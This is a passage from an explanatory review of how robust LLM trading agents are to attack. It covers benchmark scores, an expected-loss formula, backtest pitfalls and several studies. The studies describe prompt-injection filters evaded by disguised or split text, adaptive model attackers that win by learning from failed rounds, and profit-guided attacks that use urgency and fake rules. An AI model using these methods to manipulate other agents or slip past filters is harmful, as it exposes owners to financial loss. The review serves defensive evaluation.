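The noisy condition adds random price changes with a standard deviation of 2% and occasional volume spikes. The mixed condition also alters trends and adds false breakouts, in which the price appears to leave its usual range. The last condition adds coordinated false signals aimed at common trading rules. The table shows five of the models.

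| Model | Unaltered | Noisy | Mixed | False signals | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 62.7 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 55.2 | 51.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.2 | 46.7 | 47.0 | 49.2 | 47.4 |
| GPT-4o | 43.1 | 42.7 | 50.1 | 49.1 | 44.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 32.9 | 33.8 | 33.5 | 32.7 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 | 32.6 | 33.2 | 33.5 | 33.1 |

Seven of the 12 models, including the last two in the table, scored between 32 and about 34 in every condition. Yuan and colleagues suspect that these models hardly traded, or bought once and held. They don't publish the number of trades, but seven such different models would be unlikely to get almost the same score in every condition if they were trading actively.

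A measure based only on the change in score would rank these seven models among the most robust. Qwen3-8B kept all of its score under false signals, while Gemma3-27B lost 12%. But Gemma3-27B scored higher than all seven in every condition. An agent that never trades would have a perfect record by this measure, even though it would be useless.

Gemma3-27B's score fell by 28.5 points under random noise but by only 7.5 points under signals designed to mislead it. Yuan and colleagues call it the most exploitable model because of the larger drop, but that drop shows sensitivity to bad data more than to an attacker. Even this is uncertain, because they ran each model only once on a small set of tasks.

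### Expected loss

To combine how often attacks work with what they cost, an owner can estimate

expected loss = attempts × success rate × average loss per success

Suppose two agents each manage $20,000 and face ten attacks. The first resists 95% of attacks but puts the whole account into one stock, and a successful attack costs 10% of the investment. The second resists only 80%, but a program outside the model limits each trade to $2,000.

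| | Robustness | Loss per success | Expected loss from ten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without a limit | 95% | $2,000 | 10 × 0.05 × $2,000 = $1,000 |
| Agent with a limit | 80% | $200 | 10 × 0.20 × $200 = $400 |

The agent with the lower robustness percentage is expected to lose less. Its robustness would have to fall to 50% before its expected loss reached $1,000.

An average doesn't show the range of possible losses. If the attacks are independent, the first agent has a 60% chance of losing nothing and a 9% chance of losing at least $4,000. The second is more likely to lose something, but it can't lose more than $2,000 even if all ten attacks succeed.

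Limits of this kind also reduce losses when nobody is attacking. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026) tested position caps, stop-losses and an automatic trading halt together on data from 2015 to 2026. Across 50 sets of randomly chosen purchases, these rules lowered the median maximum drawdown from 37% to 28% and left the Sharpe ratio unchanged. Limits also reduce the profit from good trades, so an owner should compare the losses they prevent with what they cost in ordinary trading.

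To use the formula, testers need to know the loss from successful attacks, which they can't infer from the success rate. The formula also gives a misleading answer if they measure that loss over a single favourable period. Wang and Saxena's results for forced buying, for example, would give a negative expected loss, as if attacks benefited the owner.

### What backtests can't show

Errors in the clean run carry over into the estimated cost of an attack. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, reviewed 18 studies of agents trading without an attacker. None of the applicable studies fully reported when each piece of information became available, what the model might remember about the test period, or how much trading cost.

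Timing mistakes in a backtest can make news appear far more valuable than it is. Wang tested a simple rule that buys after good company news and sells short after bad news. When the backtest matched headlines to prices by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade, partly by trading at 4 p.m. on headlines published later that evening. When the backtest used the correct publication times and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.067%. If a run without an attack contained this timing error, it would exaggerate how much the agent loses when an attacker falsifies the news.

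A model may also have memorized what happened in the test period, which can make it look more resistant to false news than it would be in live trading. When Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved during parts of 2022, without giving it any data, it got the direction right 75% of the time.

Leaving out trading costs can hide much of the damage. Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction of TradingAgents whose Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after them. Costs matter even more when an attack causes extra trades. The altered prompts in Yan and colleagues' study led to 344 additional trades in a $5,000 account. At $1 each, those trades would have cost 6.9% of the account, about as much as the reported fall in return.

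A backtest of one agent also leaves out the losses that occur when many agents sell at once and cause a crash. Live trading includes real costs and price movements. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 agents that traded their users' ether for 21 days. But nobody can repeat a day of live trading without the attack for comparison. A platform with thousands of practice accounts could instead show false news to a random half of them and compare the two groups' average results. This would measure the loss under current market conditions, though practice trades, like those in a backtest, don't move prices.

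## What tests of known attacks say about unknown ones

Testers can only measure attacks they have thought of, whether they count changed decisions or lost money. An agent that resists 95% of a list of known attacks can be called 95% safe only if the list covers what attackers can do, attackers choose from it at random, and they learn nothing from failed attempts.

A short calculation shows how much depends on coverage. If a share w of real attacks are of the listed types and succeed at rate k, and all others succeed at rate u, the overall success rate is

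w·k + (1 − w)·u

An agent might be fooled by 5% of attacks of the types listed in a test and 50% of all others. If 80% of real attacks were of listed types, the agent would resist 86% of real attacks. If only half were, it would resist 72.5%. The test measures how often listed types succeed, but not how often other types do or what share of real attacks are of listed types. That share will probably fall over time because attackers have a reason to avoid whatever defenders already block.

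### Filters fitted to the list

An extreme example is a filter that stores the text of 100 known attacks and blocks only exact copies. It would score 100% on a test of those attacks, but changing one word would get any of them past it. Language models can have a similar weakness. Gemini usually recognised the 2013 AP hoax but nearly always sold when Obama's title replaced his name.

In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) measured how far a trained filter generalises. Akhi used a program to generate 5,441 malicious and harmless prompts, and trained a small language model to tell them apart. The filter classified every prompt correctly when tested on a random tenth of the training prompts, but 70% of those test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt.

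Akhi then left three types of attack out of the training data: disguised text (for example, written backwards or in a code such as base64), instructions split into pieces, and attacks in other languages. On a test that included these types, accuracy fell to 75.5%. Calling every prompt malicious would have been 66% accurate. The table leaves out the attacks in other languages, which numbered only eight.

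| Type of attack | In the training data? | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction inside a document | Yes | 100% |
| Instruction after a document | Yes | 100% |
| Instruction split into pieces | No | 88% |
| Disguised text | No | 18% |

The attacks in the first two rows also had new wording, so the filter did generalise within the attack types it was trained on. It missed only attacks of other types.

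Adding just 24 examples of split and disguised attacks raised the filter's accuracy on the remaining ones, mixed with harmless prompts, from 66.7% to 96.5%. However, the filter had learned to treat the format itself as malicious. On new kinds of disguised text, it detected 96% of malicious prompts but recognised only 9% of harmless ones, down from 92%. Blocking all coded text would do a trading agent little harm, since such text is rare in financial news, but if a filter learned to block all urgent reports about a company in the same way, the agent would miss news it needs.

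### Withholding attack types

The most direct way to estimate u is to leave some attack types out of development and then test on them. The results vary widely. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. The researchers left out each of four attack families in turn, and the detector caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from the missing family with no false alarms. *BASIS* (2026) reports that detectors trained on one of six kinds of injected instruction also worked on the other five.

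The withheld attacks in these two studies may have been more like the ones in training. The six kinds in *BASIS* all seem to be variations on a readable instruction, whereas Akhi's disguises change the text itself. The detectors also work differently, so we can't tell from this comparison why the results differ. A test on withheld types is a good guide to new attacks only if the new ones are about as unfamiliar as the withheld ones. It also works only once, because a type is no longer unknown after developers have used it to repair the filter.

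None of these tests involves trading, but the method would also apply to trading agents. Developers could build a news check using invented events and then test it on fake indicator panels. A harder test would withhold a whole attack route during development, for instance by developing a defence against false news and then testing it against falsified prices.

### Attackers who learn from failure

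*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) used language models as attackers. In each of 21 scenarios, a defending model performs a task, such as assessing a supplier or drafting replies to customers, and the attacker controls part of the defender's input. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds. After each round, it receives the defender's reply and the result of the attack, then generates a new attempt. The defender has no memory of earlier rounds. The study tested three models in both roles, for a total of 945 contests.

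| Defender | Attacker succeeds in round 1 | Attacker succeeds within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

A test with one attempt per contest would have given these models a robustness of 99% to 100%. The success rate was still rising when the contests ended, so the figures for 15 rounds aren't upper limits. An earlier conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher figures, 8.3% to 19.0%.

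The rise could have happened without the attackers learning anything, because a 1% chance per attempt adds up to 14% over 15 independent attempts. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a comparison on three scenarios. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, and attackers that couldn't won none. The true rate without this information could be almost 10%, but the difference is too large to be chance. Published figures collected by Wang and Saxena also suggest that adaptive attacks succeed far more often than fixed ones, though the figures come from different tests and models.

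Attackers can also choose the attack that suits their target. Jain and colleagues repeated two scenarios with 60 contests per defender.

| Scenario | Success against Opus | Success against Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| A coding assistant must keep a password secret | 50% | 5% |
| A reviewer must not let forged authority decide a paper's acceptance | 0% | 43% |
| **Average** | **25%** | **24%** |

The models' averages are almost equal, but an attacker who knew which model it faced would choose a different attack for each and succeed about half the time. The researchers picked these scenarios because the first results had differed so much, so most gaps will be smaller. A defence can also stop one attack and not another. Adding a paragraph that told the models to trust the original material over later additions reduced successful forgeries from 13 in 45 contests to none, but the password leaked in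 18 of 45 contests with or without it.

Replaying known attacks is a poor substitute for developing new ones. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful series of attempts, which worked 67% of the time against the same model but only 12% against the other two. A list of attacks collected on one model can therefore make another look safer than it is. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, for example, Wang and Saxena tested Gemini and Claude with the false news items that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini. Items developed against Gemini and Claude would probably have changed more of their decisions.

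None of the 21 scenarios involves trading, and an outsider rarely sees how someone else's trading agent responds to a post. But an attacker can practise on a copy of the agent, because the code for TradingAgents is public and anyone can connect the same model to the same kinds of news and prices.

### Attackers guided by profit

A trader always knows how much money an attack made. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) made this the attacker's only feedback. In one of their four economic games, two players negotiate how to divide 100 units. Each has costs of 30, so a deal leaves 40 to share, and both get zero if they don't agree. A program generates variations of the attacker's instructions, tries them against a fixed target model, and keeps the most profitable.

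Before this search, the attacker gained an average of 20 to 22 units against each of the six models, about half of what was available. Afterwards it gained 39 to 65 units, and all six models lost money on average, although they could have avoided this by refusing the deal. The worst result was a loss of 25 units per game.

Most of the successful messages used urgency, fake technical problems and made-up rules rather than injected instructions, so a list of known injections would have missed them.

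The researchers then had each target model summarise its most damaging games as a short list of warnings, and added that list to the model's prompt. All six models made a profit, averaging between 1.6 and 9.3 units. But they were playing the same attacker as in those games, so these scores are also against a known attack. The researchers report early signs that most of the improved models also hold up against newly trained attackers, but a minority need further rounds of repair.

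Bargaining by message is quite different from trading on an exchange, and the attacker could practise against a target that didn't change. But the idea also applies to markets. Byrd's simulated trader discovered spoofing with only its own profit to guide it.

### Guarantees for small numerical changes

Some defences have a mathematical guarantee that covers every attack up to a certain size, including ones nobody has tried. Randomized smoothing averages a model's forecasts over many copies of the input, each with random noise added, so a small change to the input can move the average only slightly. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) develops such guarantees for forecasts of a single series, and *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022) develops them for several series at once.

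For a model that outputs a probability, the guarantee takes this form:

change in forecast ≤ 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and d is the size of the attack, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose σ is 10 cents, the forecast of a rise is 55%, and the agent buys above 60%. An attack with a d of 1 cent can move the forecast by at most 4 points, so it can't trigger a purchase. (In practice, averaging a limited number of forecasts adds a small error.)

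Realistic attacks can exceed this size. Nehemya and colleagues changed the prices of their cheapest group of stocks by an average of 4 cents. Changing 25 prices by 4 cents each gives a d of 4 × √25, or 20 cents, and under the guarantee, the forecast could then move by up to 68 points. Lowering that limit to 5 points would require noise of about $1.60 per price, which would hide the small movements the model is meant to detect.

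The guarantee doesn't cover false news, because the size of a change in wording is a poor measure of the change in meaning. Replacing "profit" with "loss" changes one word but reverses the report, and an invented arrest isn't a small change to any genuine story. The guarantee also doesn't cover a large spoofed order, because that isn't a small numerical change.

### Rating controls instead of attacks

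A limit on position size works no matter what caused the agent to trade, so an owner can check for such controls without knowing every attack. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena checked 15 published trading designs this way, using a checklist to rate each on four measures of coping with market shocks and five of security. To get full credit for limiting losses, for example, a design needs a numerical limit and a program that enforces it without relying on the language model.

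None of the 60 ratings for coping with shocks gave full credit, and 39 gave no credit. Nine of the 75 security ratings gave full credit, in each case because the design lacked the vulnerable part, such as long-term memory, not because the design protected that part.

The ratings depend partly on who makes them and what they read.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two people rating the same papers | 126 of 135 ratings (93%) |
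| The researchers and a language model | 47% |
| Seven papers and their released code | 39 of 63 ratings (62%) |

The code scored better than the paper in 21 of the 24 cases where the two differed. Ten of those better scores are due to the released code being unable to place orders, so they would disappear once someone connected it to a broker. The three worse scores are all for QuantAgent, whose code lacks the risk agent and stop-loss described in its paper.

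The code ratings are less certain than the paper ratings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 assigned most of them after seeing the paper ratings, which may have influenced it. Wang and Saxena made it cite the relevant lines of code and settled disagreements between three runs. But they had concluded from the low agreement in the second row that detailed rating still needs human experts.

No credit means only that the paper doesn't describe the control, and a running system may still have it. Full credit doesn't show how well a control works. Measuring that takes a separate test, such as their market simulation with halts and hard limits.

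### Managing risk without a robust model

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies don't need a robust model at all. Making a model robust usually lowers its ordinary accuracy, and attacks may be too rare to justify that. If A is the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of its predictions that are under attack, and z the accuracy lost by making it robust, the two models are equally good when

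p · A = z

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate when it isn't attacked, and attacks target 1% of predictions, a robust model is worth having only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%. This assumes that every error costs the same, that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that attacks don't make the robust model less accurate.

By this formula, the adversarial training that Nehemya and colleagues tested would rarely be worthwhile. It lowered accuracy from about 70% to 60%. To make up for that loss, about one forecast in seven would have to be under attack, and more in practice because many attacks still succeeded. But if an attack cost 20 times as much as an ordinary error, attacks on fewer than one forecast in a hundred would be enough. The share of forecasts attacked may also change, since an agent that is easy to exploit will attract more attacks.

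Raff and colleagues instead recommend measures such as restricting who can use the model, checking a random sample of its predictions, and retraining it often so that prepared attacks stop working. Restricting access does little to protect an agent that reads public news, but checking a sample of trades would help an owner estimate how often attacks occur.

The researchers also make an exception for banks and other financial institutions, which face a constant threat of attack because the potential rewards are high. They advise these firms to make their highest-risk models more robust and also change the process around them. Thousands of customers' agent accounts that use the same model could be worth attacking together, even if each holds only a few thousand dollars.

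### Catching regressions and comparing versions

A fixed list of attacks is useful for checking whether an update has made an agent worse. If the old version failed 5 of 100 attacks and the new one fails 12 on the same data, with the same instructions and scoring rule, the owner has a reason to delay the update. Testers should record the result of each attack as well as the total, because two versions could each fail five attacks with none in common, which would mean the update had introduced five new weaknesses.

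Each attack also needs several runs. In the replays by Jain and colleagues, a third of the attempts failed even against the model that the same attack had already succeeded against. One failed rerun after an update therefore doesn't show that the update fixed the weakness.

Comparisons between versions of an agent are fair only if developers haven't tuned one of them to the list of known attacks. Hiding some of the attacks from developers helps, because a version that improves only on the visible ones has probably been tuned to them. A drop in the score that persists over repeated runs is informative even without hidden attacks, since tuning to the list wouldn't explain why the agent now resists fewer of the attacks on it.
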